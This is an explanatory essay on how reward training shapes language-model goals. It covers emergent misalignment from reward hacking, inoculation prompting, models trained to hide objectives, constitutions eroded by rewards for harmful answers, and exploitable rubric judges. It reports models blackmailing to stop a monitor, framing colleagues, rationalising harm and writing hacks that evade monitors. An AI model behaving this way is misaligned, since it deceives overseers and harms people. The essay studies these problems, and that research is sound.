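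Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model behave badly in general. This goes further than the earlier joke example, because the coding attempts contained no blackmail or betrayal to reinforce. The usual explanation is that the model had already learned from its training text to associate cheating with being a bad AI, so reinforcing the cheating also made it act like a bad AI in other ways.

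Safety training on chat-style prompts then made the model behave well in chat, but it continued to misbehave in agentic tasks, where a model uses tools and takes actions.

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with open models, because outsiders can't use Claude's weights or Anthropic's training tasks. They reproduced the hacking reliably but the misalignment only inconsistently. Most of the misalignment appeared in two tests. In one, the model can use blackmail to stop the introduction of a monitor that would detect misaligned AI. In the other, the model works as a trading assistant and can gain a larger role by framing a human colleague for a compliance violation. The table gives the rates for Olmo models that had learned about the shortcuts from documents.

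| Model and run | Disrupting the monitor | Framing a colleague | Average over all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first | 4% | 65% | 12.8% |
| Olmo 7B, second | 10% | 39% | 10.0% |
| Olmo 32B, first | 9% | 25% | 6.3% |
| Olmo 32B, second | 15% | 15% | 5.7% |

Some of the misalignment in the 7B runs may have another cause, because a comparison model with no opportunity to hack also became slightly more misaligned. Rewarding a model for cheating also doesn't determine what else it learns. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) taught gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight OpenAI model, to hack coding tasks and found that severe emergent misalignment stayed near zero.

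### One line in the prompt

MacDiarmid and colleagues repeated their training but varied how the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a task, described the hacks. When the prompt presented hacking as acceptable, the model still hacked in more than 99% of attempts, but its misalignment elsewhere was 75–90% lower. This method is called inoculation prompting.

The tests gave a successful hack the same score under either prompt, but the update could still differ because it depends on more than the score. In Bay and Yearick's formula, the change $s$ makes an answer more likely *after the prompt it followed*. Even if the advantage is 1.73 in both cases, a rewarded hack strengthens doing something permitted when the prompt permits hacking, and strengthens ignoring a request when the prompt asks for an honest solution.

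Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found the same effect in Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. They trained it on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests. One of their prompts included the line "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". By the end of training, models that learned to hack did so in nearly every attempt, with or without such a line. Hacking made the models trained without one more misaligned on a combined measure of ten behaviors, but those trained with one scored about the same as models that had never learned to hack.

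Golechha and colleagues found no clear benefit from inoculation prompts. In their runs with Olmo 7B, models with these prompts had the highest rates of disrupting the monitor and framing a colleague. These runs used a penalty that kept the model near its starting point, and later runs suggested that this penalty reduces misalignment. There may therefore have been little misalignment for the prompts to remove, but inoculation still doesn't work reliably everywhere.

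### Why would permission make a difference?

One explanation is that if the developers have said hacking is fine, a model that hacks can still be one that does as they ask, so it doesn't have to become the kind of AI that defies them.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues proposed another explanation in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), which is that the prompt leaves training less to change. Suppose a model normally cheats in 10% of its answers and is trained on examples that all contain cheating. Training has to raise the cheating rate by 90 percentage points. If an instruction already makes the model cheat 95% of the time, training only has to raise the rate by 5 points, so it puts less pressure on the model to cheat everywhere. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues expressed this idea mathematically in a second paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025). In their simple mathematical model, the best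 instruction brings out as much of the bad trait and as little of the good one as possible, so that training still has to teach the good trait.

In a discussion of this second paper, a member of the project said that the team had moved from the first explanation toward the second, that inoculation works because the prompt asks for worse behavior than the training data contains. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report something similar in *Teaching Claude Why*. They put an instruction to be ruthless before well-behaved responses, and training on these pairs reduced misalignment by more.

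Both papers on inoculation studied supervised training, in which a model imitates examples that somebody else chose. Alex Mallen, who worked on the second, pointed out that supervised training needed quite specific instructions, such as telling the model to write code that works only on the given test case. Anthropic's general permission was enough in reinforcement learning. A likely reason is that a model in reinforcement learning writes its own hacks in response to the prompt, whereas in supervised training a general prompt may not bring out the particular hack in the example.

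The most serious objection is that inoculation may only hide the behavior. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that training with a fixed prompt can make a trait depend on that prompt being present, even if the prompt is arbitrary. The model then looks better in tests simply because the prompt is missing. When they varied the wording of the prompts during training, this effect shrank and more of the unwanted trait appeared in tests. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which two Qwen models hacked at rates near 100% with their training instruction and almost never without it.

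*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* compared prompts that call for the unwanted trait with placebo prompts. The trait-eliciting prompts reduced emergent misalignment more, and some of the protection remained when the prompt was present during testing. Strong inoculation reduced the rate from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%. The prompt's meaning therefore seems to matter, and inoculation seems to do more than make the same bad disposition depend on a trigger, although part of the benefit probably does come from tying the behavior to the prompt.

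Inoculation also has trouble teaching a model a better behavior to replace the bad one. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* studied models that agree with users' false claims. Inoculation rarely got these models to correct the claims, which requires more than no longer agreeing with them.

The prompt may have changed the model's character or only the circumstances in which it misbehaves. Either way, the difference in outcomes didn't come from the checker, which scored hacks the same way under every prompt.

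### An objective that came partly from documents

In the hacking experiment, text changed what the model learned from a reward. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) used text to supply part of the objective. They wanted a model with a secret goal so that teams of investigators could practise finding it.

The first stage trained the model on synthetic documents that presented 52 invented biases of reward models as fact. *Diff Mining* (2026), which later used the same setup to test a method of detecting such goals, gives two examples. Reward models supposedly prefer recipes with chocolate, even where it is completely inappropriate, and penalize a certain feature of the programming language Kotlin.

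A later stage rewarded the model for exploiting some of these biases. The researchers kept the others out of that training, and when they later tested the model on them, it exploited those too. It had learned to do whatever it believed reward models would rate highly. Further training then taught it to conceal this.

Suppose that training rewarded adding chocolate and never involved Kotlin. A habit of adding chocolate and a goal of getting high scores from reward models would earn the same reward. Only the goal would affect how the model treats Kotlin, and only because the model had read documents about how reward models supposedly rate it. The reward taught the model to act on its beliefs about what reward models favor, and those beliefs came from the documents. The o3 researchers later used the same separation between reward and beliefs for measurement.

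This supports the widening claim in one respect, because a model acquired part of a very odd objective without any checker scoring that part. But a program or a model judge could easily have scored chocolate in a recipe, so the experiment shows that a goal can extend beyond what training scored, but not that training can instill a goal that nobody could score. The researchers also set out to build this objective and chose documents and rewards that fitted together.

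### Goals from documents and written principles

Developers now use the same technique to give models the goals they intend. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a written specification of their values, then fine-tuned them on examples of good behavior. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which specification the documents described. In one experiment, the documents linked a preference for certain cheeses to pro-American values, and training a model on one trait then also produced the other.

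Li and colleagues fine-tuned on examples, but Jose and Stastny got a similar result with outcome training. They wrote roughly 19,000 documents in which AIs that reward hack also tend to judge actions by their consequences. After being trained on these documents and then learning to hack, Llama gave many more consequence-based answers to moral questions. Neither the documents nor the hacking had this effect alone. So the same coding reward led to different moral reasoning in models that had been trained on different documents. The model's prior filled in something the reward didn't specify, as it did when random rewards led Qwen to write more code.

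Their attempt to inoculate the model with documents went badly. They trained Llama on about 56,000 documents (some 200 million tokens) that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model adopted this view, defended it when challenged and applied it to its own hacks. But after learning to hack, it was more misaligned than models trained without the documents. The four runs with documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on the combined measure, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the five runs without them.

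Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create a new association more easily than they can break an old one. The link between hacking and bad AIs presumably comes from a much larger amount of pretraining text, and more documents about hacking may even have strengthened it. They tested one model and one set of tasks, so the distinction is tentative. But the result is a good reason not to treat a model's stated values as evidence of how it will respond to later rewards.

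Text can have a larger effect when it is part of pretraining. For *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and asked them to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios. Including synthetic documents about well-behaved AIs, as about 1% of the training text, reduced the share of bad choices from 45% to 9%. In scenarios that none of the documents were written to match, the share fell from 40% to 6%.

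The models then went through the same fine-tuning on conversations and preferred answers. When prompted to behave well, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs still chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Documents about badly behaved AIs had a much weaker effect. They raised the rate to 51% before this fine-tuning, but afterward the model trained on them did better than the ordinary one. Choosing between two written options is also an easier test than acting well over a long task.

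Anthropic's production models have also learned from such text. Kutasov and colleagues used stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the character Anthropic wants Claude to have. In an experiment, these reduced a model's rate of blackmail in a fictional dilemma from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail.

Anthropic researchers also compared ways of teaching good behavior by example. Training on about 10,000 responses in which the model resisted a temptation reduced misconduct on similar tests only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also explained the values behind the decision, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which the model advised users about their own dilemmas, worked equally well.

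In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) too, written principles seem to work best when they describe who the model is. The paper contrasts "I am risk-averse", which is evidence about a character, with a rule about what to do in one situation. The method needed more than about two million tokens to improve a Gemma model, and its effects on Qwen were weaker.

### Do these goals survive later rewards?

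To test whether the constitution's effects lasted, Kutasov and colleagues applied reinforcement learning for harmlessness to several versions of a small Claude model. The versions that had trained on the constitution kept their advantage, but the rewards favored the same behavior as the constitution. The researchers say they don't expect their methods to keep a model from learning to hack in tasks that encourage it.

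OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* got less encouraging results from training on documents about aligned AI. According to Jose and Stastny's summary, the effects often disappeared after further training and did not carry over to more realistic tests. But reinforcement learning can itself instill broad good behavior. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. They found improvements well outside the areas they had trained, and these persisted under adversarial pressure.

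Khursheed and colleagues ran a harder test, in which the later rewards contradicted the character. They taught gpt-oss-20b a constitution with five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favor America, and prefer certain cheeses. They trained it on documents, then on example answers, then with reinforcement learning in which a model judged its answers against the constitution.

They then rewarded the model for answering harmful requests written as math problems. In the original gpt-oss-20b, the rate of seriously harmful answers to such requests rose from 8% to 82% in 60 steps. The models with a constitution reached 60% in the same time and had nearly caught up after 120 steps. Rewarding them for following the constitution on some of the other prompts slowed the increase, but they still reached 65%.

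These models still referred to the constitution in their reasoning. Before 92% of their harmful answers, they argued that their rules didn't apply, for example because a shiv was "just a small weapon". The original model argued this way before 34% of its harmful answers. Khursheed and colleagues call this motivated reasoning. Training had taught the models to interpret the rule against causing harm so narrowly that it no longer stopped them.

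A second experiment rewarded the models for hacking coding tasks. The constitution did not prevent the hacking, and neither did adding questions about the constitution to about a quarter of the training. On written tasks unlike the coding ones, the models with a constitution still hacked about half as often as the original model. But on some software tasks, their hacks were harder for automated monitors to catch.

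The effects on the other rules were uneven. The models' preference for America often faded, even when the new rewards didn't penalize it, while their cheese preferences mostly survived. After the training on harmful requests, the original model lied more, but the models with a constitution lied only slightly more. Giving reasons for the constitution's rules also made little difference. This seems to conflict with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that explaining values helps, though the comparison used one small model and a single round of character training for each constitution.

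### When would the reward decide?

The narrowing claim depends on the filter in the update rule, which applies only to outcome training. When a model learns from a document about honesty, it is trained to predict every token, whether or not anyone could build a checker for honesty. Training on text can therefore instill a goal that training on a score could not, and outcome training may then strengthen that goal, weaken it or leave it unchanged.

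The outcome stage is most likely to override the earlier goal when its rewards regularly contradict that goal. In the experiment with harmful requests, half of each training batch contained the trigger, so the conflict arose constantly. As Kokotajlo noted, the earlier goal may survive where such conflicts are rare.

The stage also needs attempts at the same task to keep getting different scores. In Jose and Stastny's runs, misalignment stopped rising once nearly every attempt hacked successfully, because a group of attempts with equal scores produces no update. A developer can keep the updates coming by adding new and harder tasks. The constitution's influence held up best in situations unlike the training, and rewarding more kinds of work leaves fewer of those situations.

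Kutasov and colleagues write that AI companies have greatly expanded both the amount of outcome-based training and the range of tasks in it, and that developers can no longer assume their standard safety data will generalize as well as it used to.

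## Model judges: medical rubrics and the goblins in GPT-5

DeepSeek could train R1-Zero on mathematics because a program can check an answer by comparing two numbers. Such a program can't tell whether a reply to a worried parent is clear, complete and safe, so for tasks like this developers increasingly use a second language model as the checker. They give it a rubric, a written list of criteria for a good answer to the specific question.

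### From a checklist to a score

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, describe the usual arithmetic. Each criterion $j$ has a weight $w_j$. The judge decides whether the answer meets it, which makes $c_j$ either 1 or 0. The reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Matching an answer key is the special case with a single criterion.

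One of their medical questions is how much sodium bicarbonate a 50-year-old man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. A formula gives 780 mEq (milliequivalents, a unit of chemical quantity) as the dose to correct the acidity fully. The reference answer recommends only about 150 mEq at first, because correcting it too fast is risky. The table uses four of the rubric's seven criteria and two invented answers.

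| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| applies the formula correctly | 5 | no | yes |
| recommends about 150 mEq in the first four hours | 5 | yes | no |
| explains why the first dose should be partial | 4 | no | no |
| uses the patient's weight and blood readings | 3 | yes | yes |
| **Score** | 17 | 8/17 = 0.47 | 8/17 = 0.47 |

Answer A gives the recommended dose with little explanation. Answer B works out the full 780 mEq and tells the doctor to give all of it, about five times the recommended dose. Group-relative training would give both answers the same advantage. Gunjal and colleagues replaced the individual weights in their weighted-sum runs with one number per category, such as 1.0 for essential criteria and 0.7 for important ones, but the two answers still tie at 0.5 under that scheme.

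A small mistake by the judge would put the dangerous answer ahead. Another criterion in the full rubric, worth 3 points, requires the written calculation followed by the lower, safer dose. Answer B has the calculation but not the lower dose, so it should earn none of those points. If the judge awards them for the calculation alone, B leads by 11 points to 8.

### Gains in medicine and science

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B separately on about 20,000 medical questions and about 20,000 science questions. OpenAI models wrote the rubrics from reference answers, and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, judged the responses. The researchers compared rubrics with two simpler rewards, in which the judge rated each response from 1 to 10, either without further guidance or with a reference answer.

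In the most successful version, the judge saw the whole rubric and gave a single rating, which replaced the weighted sum. On HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations with scoring criteria written by physicians, the resulting model scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than the model trained on unguided ratings. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, it scored up to 7% higher. Its advantage over the reference-answer method was small.

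A smaller experiment, which trained on 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested on 1,000 others, shows where the improvement came from.

| What the judge saw besides the question and the answer | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| nothing | 23.9% |
| a reference answer | 31.7% |
| a rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| a rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |
| a rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

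Giving the judge only a reference answer accounts for nearly two thirds of the gap between the first row and the last. Much of the benefit therefore came from telling the judge what a good answer contains, with or without a checklist.

GPT-4o-mini judged the answers both in training and in the HealthBench test, so a model that had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes would also have scored higher on the test. The GPQA result is more reliable evidence because a multiple-choice answer is either right or wrong.

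### Models that judge themselves

Moonshot AI used rubrics on a much larger scale for Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters that it released in July 2025. K2 received verifiable rewards on tasks with checkable answers. For creative writing and open-ended questions, K2 compared pairs of its own answers using rubrics, and those comparisons set the reward. Some rubrics covered general qualities such as clarity, natural conversation and objectivity, and Moonshot's staff wrote others for particular tasks.

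To prevent reward hacking, two further rules barred answers from opening with praise for the user or the question, and from explaining why they were good answers. Moonshot also kept updating K2 as a judge with results from the checkable tasks, to give its judgments on subjective tasks some basis in fact.

The company warned that its rules, which discouraged disclaimers and favored single, clear recommendations, may make K2 sound too certain when a question is ambiguous. Nobody wanted an overconfident model, but rules against padding and vagueness also penalize honest expressions of doubt.

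Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, tested separate judges and self-judging on tasks where a program could check the outcome. Their training prompts contained explicit instructions about features such as format, length and keywords. One model turned each prompt into a checklist, a second judged the answers item by item, and the reward was the fraction of items satisfied. Cohere's Command R7B rose from 73.9% to 85.0% on IFEval, the instruction-following test that DeepSeek also used. The same training with exact rules as the checker reached 88.9%.

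This is some of the best evidence for model judges, because the program that measured the improvement played no part in the reward. The judge and the checklist both mattered. In shorter runs with the stronger judge, Command R7B's own checklists led to 81.0%, a better model's checklists to 84.0%, and the true list of constraints to 86.6%.

Breaking a task into items also makes judging more accurate. The smaller of the two judges recognized only 48% of correct answers when it judged whether a whole answer followed every instruction, but 87% of satisfied items when it judged one instruction at a time. Averaging reduces the remaining noise. If the judge's errors are independent, the variance of an average over $K$ items is at most $1/(4K)$, which is 0.25 for one verdict and 0.05 for five. But averaging also gives partial credit, so an answer that follows two instructions out of three scores 0.67,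 even if the third was the one that mattered.

Self-judging went badly without safeguards. Dash and colleagues first used the untrained Command R7B as a fixed judge, and the trained model did not improve. They then had one model both write and judge, so every update changed both abilities. Over 400 steps, its measured reward rose while its IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1%. They call this "always-yes collapse" because the model ends up approving nearly everything it writes.

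A separate judge doesn't change during training, so the model can raise its score only by changing its answers. When the same parameters both answer and judge, an update can also raise the score by making the judge more lenient, and training doesn't distinguish between the two. This requires no intent on the model's part. Dash and colleagues prevented the collapse by training the judge on labeled examples, taking several votes on each item, and penalizing approvals of failed answers. With these measures, the model reached 77.0% after 100 steps.

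### Higher scores, worse answers

Even a separate judge can approve answers it shouldn't. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science rubrics with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, gpt-oss-120b. Gunjal, a coauthor, had used GPT-4o-mini a year earlier. A panel of three leading models from different companies graded the same answers, but its grades did not affect training.

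At regular intervals, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to mark as satisfied and measured the weighted share that all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | stayed between 15% and 21% | stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, the model was getting most of its new credit for things that the panel judged to be missing from its answers. HealthBench scores for this run peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of their gain by step 450. With the strong judge, scores were still rising at the end of the run.

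The two judges made the same kinds of mistakes, though the weak one made about seven times as many. The most common mistake, about a third of the total, was accepting an answer that met only one part of a multi-part criterion, as in the bicarbonate example. They also gave credit for claims that the answer only implied, or for text on roughly the right topic.

A rubric can also leave out things that matter, and a better judge did not solve that problem. In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answer on 78.4% when it did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

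Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that rubrics mostly reward an answer for what it includes. Such criteria made up 90.2% of the weight in their rubrics, while criteria that checked whether claims were true or something was absent made up 8.6%. Listing every way an answer could mislead is much harder than listing the facts it should contain. Their evidence is only correlational, but the earlier rubric study offers some support. Removing that study's criteria about pitfalls left the HealthBench score at 37.2%, perhaps because the model-written criteria did not cover the mistakes that mattered.

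*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows how the weighted sum can make this worse. After Qwen3-4B was trained on medical rubrics, its coverage of the detailed rubric criteria on HealthBench questions rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its appropriateness score on the same questions, based on separate physician-written criteria not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

After this training, the model answered the message "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters. The reply failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was that a referral should not be buried in text. In another case, the advice to call 911 first appeared after 2,165 characters.

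The researchers could see the problem before training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and measured how the reward changed. Rewording an answer without changing its meaning changed the reward by about 1 point. Naming a specific item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. A correct decision about how urgent a case is may count only as much as a reminder to drink water, which is much easier for a model to produce.

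A model can also earn credit by praising its own answers. In runs described in *OPD Before RL* (2026), some answers claimed to be correct or to satisfy the rubric, and the judge could give these high scores. Moonshot's rule against self-justification was meant to stop this exploit. At one point in training, all eight answers got full rubric credit in 41.2% of groups, so the scores on those prompts could no longer be used to tell good answers from ones that only claimed to be good.

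### Bias, or just disagreement?

Two judges can disagree without either model having learned to exploit anything. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the judge's score for an answer $y$ as

$$J(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + B(y) + \epsilon$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real quality, $B$ is the combined effect of biases such as a liking for long or flattering answers, and $\epsilon$ is noise. Group-relative training ignores any bias that is the same for every answer, so only differences in bias affect the update.

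*Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out that a fixed bias shifts a judge's scores by a constant amount, so it can't explain why one judge's scores rise during training while a stronger judge's fall. The opposite movements in the medical experiments are therefore much better evidence of exploitation than a simple disagreement between the judges' scores would be.

The stronger judges are still models, and they may miss the same problems as the judges used in training. Mahmoud and colleagues found that their panel agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with one another. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, physicians wrote the criteria for appropriateness, but a model applied them.

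The harm also depends on the subject. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judges made blind comparisons without rubrics. The table gives the share of pairs in which each judge preferred the *untrained* model.

| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

Rubric training appears to have worked very well in writing and badly in medicine. Extra detail may improve a story, but in an emergency it can hide the one sentence that matters. In the science row, two capable judges reached almost opposite conclusions, so it is hard to say whether that training succeeded.

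### Repairing the reward

One fix, from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, keeps the rubric's criteria but changes how they are combined into a score. It divides them into a few groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. Suppose a group requires a correct decision about urgency, which the model makes 20% of the time, and a reminder to drink water, which it includes 30% of the time. Suppose also that the two criteria have equal weight and are met independently.

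| Change in the model | Gain in expected score, weighted sum | Gain, both required |
|---|---|---|
| reminder rises from 30% to 100% | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| decision then rises from 20% to 90% | 0.35 | 0.70 |

Both improvements earn the same reward under the sum. When the answer needs both, learning to make the right decision earns five times as much as learning to add the reminder. The method also gives each group a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's credit. It raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 36.8 and coverage from 32.1 to 35.0, but the untrained model scored 54.1 on appropriateness, so training still lowered it. Shortening the trained model's answers by 42% had not improved appropriateness, so length alone did not explain the drop.

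Other methods try to make a rubric harder to exploit. According to *RubricArmor* (2026), Rubric Dropout removes random criteria at every training step, so the rubric keeps changing. RubricArmor itself checks the rubric for defects and repairs them before training starts.

*Reinforcing General Reasoning Without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) removes the judge. A model reasons about a question, and the reward is the probability the model then assigns to the reference answer. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 67.2%, compared with 65.9% for one trained with a model as the checker. But the researchers kept only questions with reference answers shorter than seven tokens, a limit that might allow "About 150 mEq" but would exclude a good reply to the parent of a feverish baby.

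Rubrics can also work alongside exact checks. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work in which combining verifiable rewards for closed problems with rubrics for open questions worked better than using either alone. It also describes rubrics that penalize faulty steps in mathematical reasoning, which checking only the final answer would miss.

### Where the goblins came from

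In the medical cases, researchers could compare the model's answers with a list of what the reward was supposed to measure. OpenAI took months to trace a stranger problem, in which its models had begun to fill their metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) explains the cause.

OpenAI first noticed the goblins in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was too familiar, and a safety researcher who had seen the word "goblin" a few times asked to include it in a check of verbal habits. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%, but this did not seem alarming at the time.

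The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and it led investigators to a feature that let users choose a personality for ChatGPT. The system prompt for one option, "Nerdy", called for playful language and enjoyment of the world's strangeness. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so mentions were about 78 times as common per Nerdy response as per other response.

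The investigators then compared answers to the same tasks from reinforcement learning, with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward that was meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the answers with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets they examined. That figure measures how widespread the preference was, not how strong it was. A strong preference may not have been necessary. As with R1's language reward, GRPO can turn a tiny difference between otherwise equal answers into advantages as large as those between right and wrong ones. (OpenAI has not said which update rule it used.)

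OpenAI also doesn't say what computed the Nerdy reward or why the reward favored creatures. Some kind of model presumably computed it, since no simple rule can measure playfulness. Perhaps mentioning a goblin was an easy way to show the style the prompt described.

The reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, but the habit spread to answers without it. During training, mentions of the creatures grew by nearly the same proportion in both kinds of answers. Answers without the prompt started from a much lower level, so the creatures remained much more common in answers with it.

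Reusing model-written text probably strengthened the habit further. Developers often use answers that a model wrote during reinforcement learning as examples for supervised training. Some of the rewarded answers contained goblins, so later models could learn the habit by imitation, without being rewarded for it. In the examples it had used to train GPT-5.5, OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

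OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the creature words from its training data. GPT-5.5 had already begun training by then, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had a Nerdy option. OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt for Codex, its coding tool, not to mention such creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The instruction appeared twice, according to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*.

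The explanation fits the evidence well, but OpenAI did not report training a second model without the Nerdy reward to see whether the goblins disappeared. It is therefore unclear how much of the spread came from the reward itself and how much from reused examples.

### Is a verbal habit evidence about goals?

There is a case for taking the goblins seriously, because they persisted when circumstances changed, as goals do. They appeared without the prompt under which they had been rewarded, in a later model that never had that prompt, and in a coding tool. No one at OpenAI had chosen them. If a reward can spread a habit of mentioning goblins this way, it could presumably spread a more consequential disposition too. In Anthropic's experiments on cheating in programming tasks, behavior rewarded in one setting led to worse behavior elsewhere.

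But a habit can persist without serving a goal. A person who says "basically" in every conversation isn't trying to get the word spoken more often. By Armstrong's test, a model with the goal of mentioning goblins would look for another way to do it when something blocked the usual one. If it couldn't use a metaphor, it might bring the conversation around to folklore or name a variable after a goblin, but OpenAI described nothing like this.

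The way the habit spread is also evidence against reward-seeking. A model that mentioned goblins because it expected a grader to reward them would have more reason to do so under the Nerdy prompt than elsewhere. Mentions grew in the same proportion in both settings, which looks more like a general change in style. This argument isn't conclusive, because the model might not have learned which reward applied to which prompt.

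Researchers could test this question directly with the method from the o3 study, by training one copy of a model on documents saying that graders like creature metaphors and users dislike them, and another copy on documents saying the reverse. If the first copy mentioned goblins more often than the second, the habit would be part of a more general aim, but if the rate was the same in both, it would be only a habit. We think the second result is more likely, and that the goblins are weak evidence about goals but good evidence that training can spread a feature no one intended to reward.

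### Which objectives a judge makes trainable

Model judges weaken the simplest form of the narrowing claim. A developer using one can describe a quality such as clarity or playfulness in a sentence and get a score within seconds. The gains in instruction-following also showed up on an independent measure, and the gains in writing were probably real too. Some of what Christiano listed as hard to measure also becomes partly measurable. A judge can assess whether an explanation is balanced and gives reasons, although the text doesn't show whether the reader ended up better informed.

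Model judges also make odd objectives easy to score, as the widening claim predicts. "Mentions a goblin" is as easy to write into a rubric as "recommends a safe dose", and a judge would probably make fewer mistakes checking it. Scoring would therefore be easier for a developer who wanted a model to talk constantly about goblins than for one who wanted it to give good medical advice.

The judges accidentally rewarded long answers, confident recommendations, comprehensive lists and whimsical metaphors, all of which people like in moderation. This may be because the judges learned from human writing and ratings, so their errors tend to exaggerate human tastes. If so, training with model judges would more often produce distorted versions of what people want than goals unrelated to it. The evidence covers only a few systems, and it comes from cases that somebody noticed.

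The overuse of "goblin" was unusually easy to notice. Once a researcher suspected the word, a program could count it in millions of answers and compare the rewards for answers with and without it. A slight preference for overstating certainty or agreeing with the user could spread through the same combination of rewards and reused text, but researchers would have no single word to search for.

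## Confessions and debate: rewarding honesty that cannot be checked directly

OpenAI could count uses of the word "goblin" because the word itself was the problem. Lies are harder to count because a lie depends on what the speaker believes as well as what it says. A language model's beliefs are roughly the information it relies on when it acts. If a model edits a test file because its code would otherwise fail, it is relying on the information that the code doesn't work, so it is lying if it then reports that the code works.

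A checker that has the facts can compare a statement with them, but it can't see the belief behind it. A factual check therefore scores the four possible combinations like this:

| | The model believes it | The model doesn't believe it |
|---|---|---|
| **True statement** | honest and correct: 1 | a lie that happens to be correct: 1 |
| **False statement** | honest mistake: 0 | successful lie: 0 |

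The check distinguishes accurate statements from inaccurate ones (the rows) but not honest intent from deceptive intent (the columns). A model that tried to deceive but got the facts right by accident gets the same reward as an honest model that got them right, and an honest mistake is penalized as much as a lie.

Honesty would still be well rewarded if the checker were perfect and the model's beliefs were mostly right. But suppose that on a set of yes-or-no questions the model's beliefs are right 95% of the time, the answer key is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. A model that says what it believes will match the key on 86% of questions, while one that has learned to predict the key could match it on all of them. About two thirds of this extra reward for dishonesty comes from questions on which the model was right and the key was wrong.

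### A separate reward for owning up

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method that scores a model's honesty separately from the quality of its work:

1. The model answers a request, and the usual rewards score the answer for correctness, style, safety and so on.
2. A system message asks the model for a report on that answer, called a confession.
3. The model lists the explicit and implicit instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgment calls.
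4. A separate reward model scores the report for the completeness of the list, the accuracy of the assessment and its coverage of uncertainties.
5. Training applies this score only to the report. Nothing in the report raises or lowers the reward for the original answer.

A model that cheats and then confesses can therefore collect both rewards. The software developer Willison (2026) quotes four OpenAI researchers who compare this to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in and still keep what it gained.

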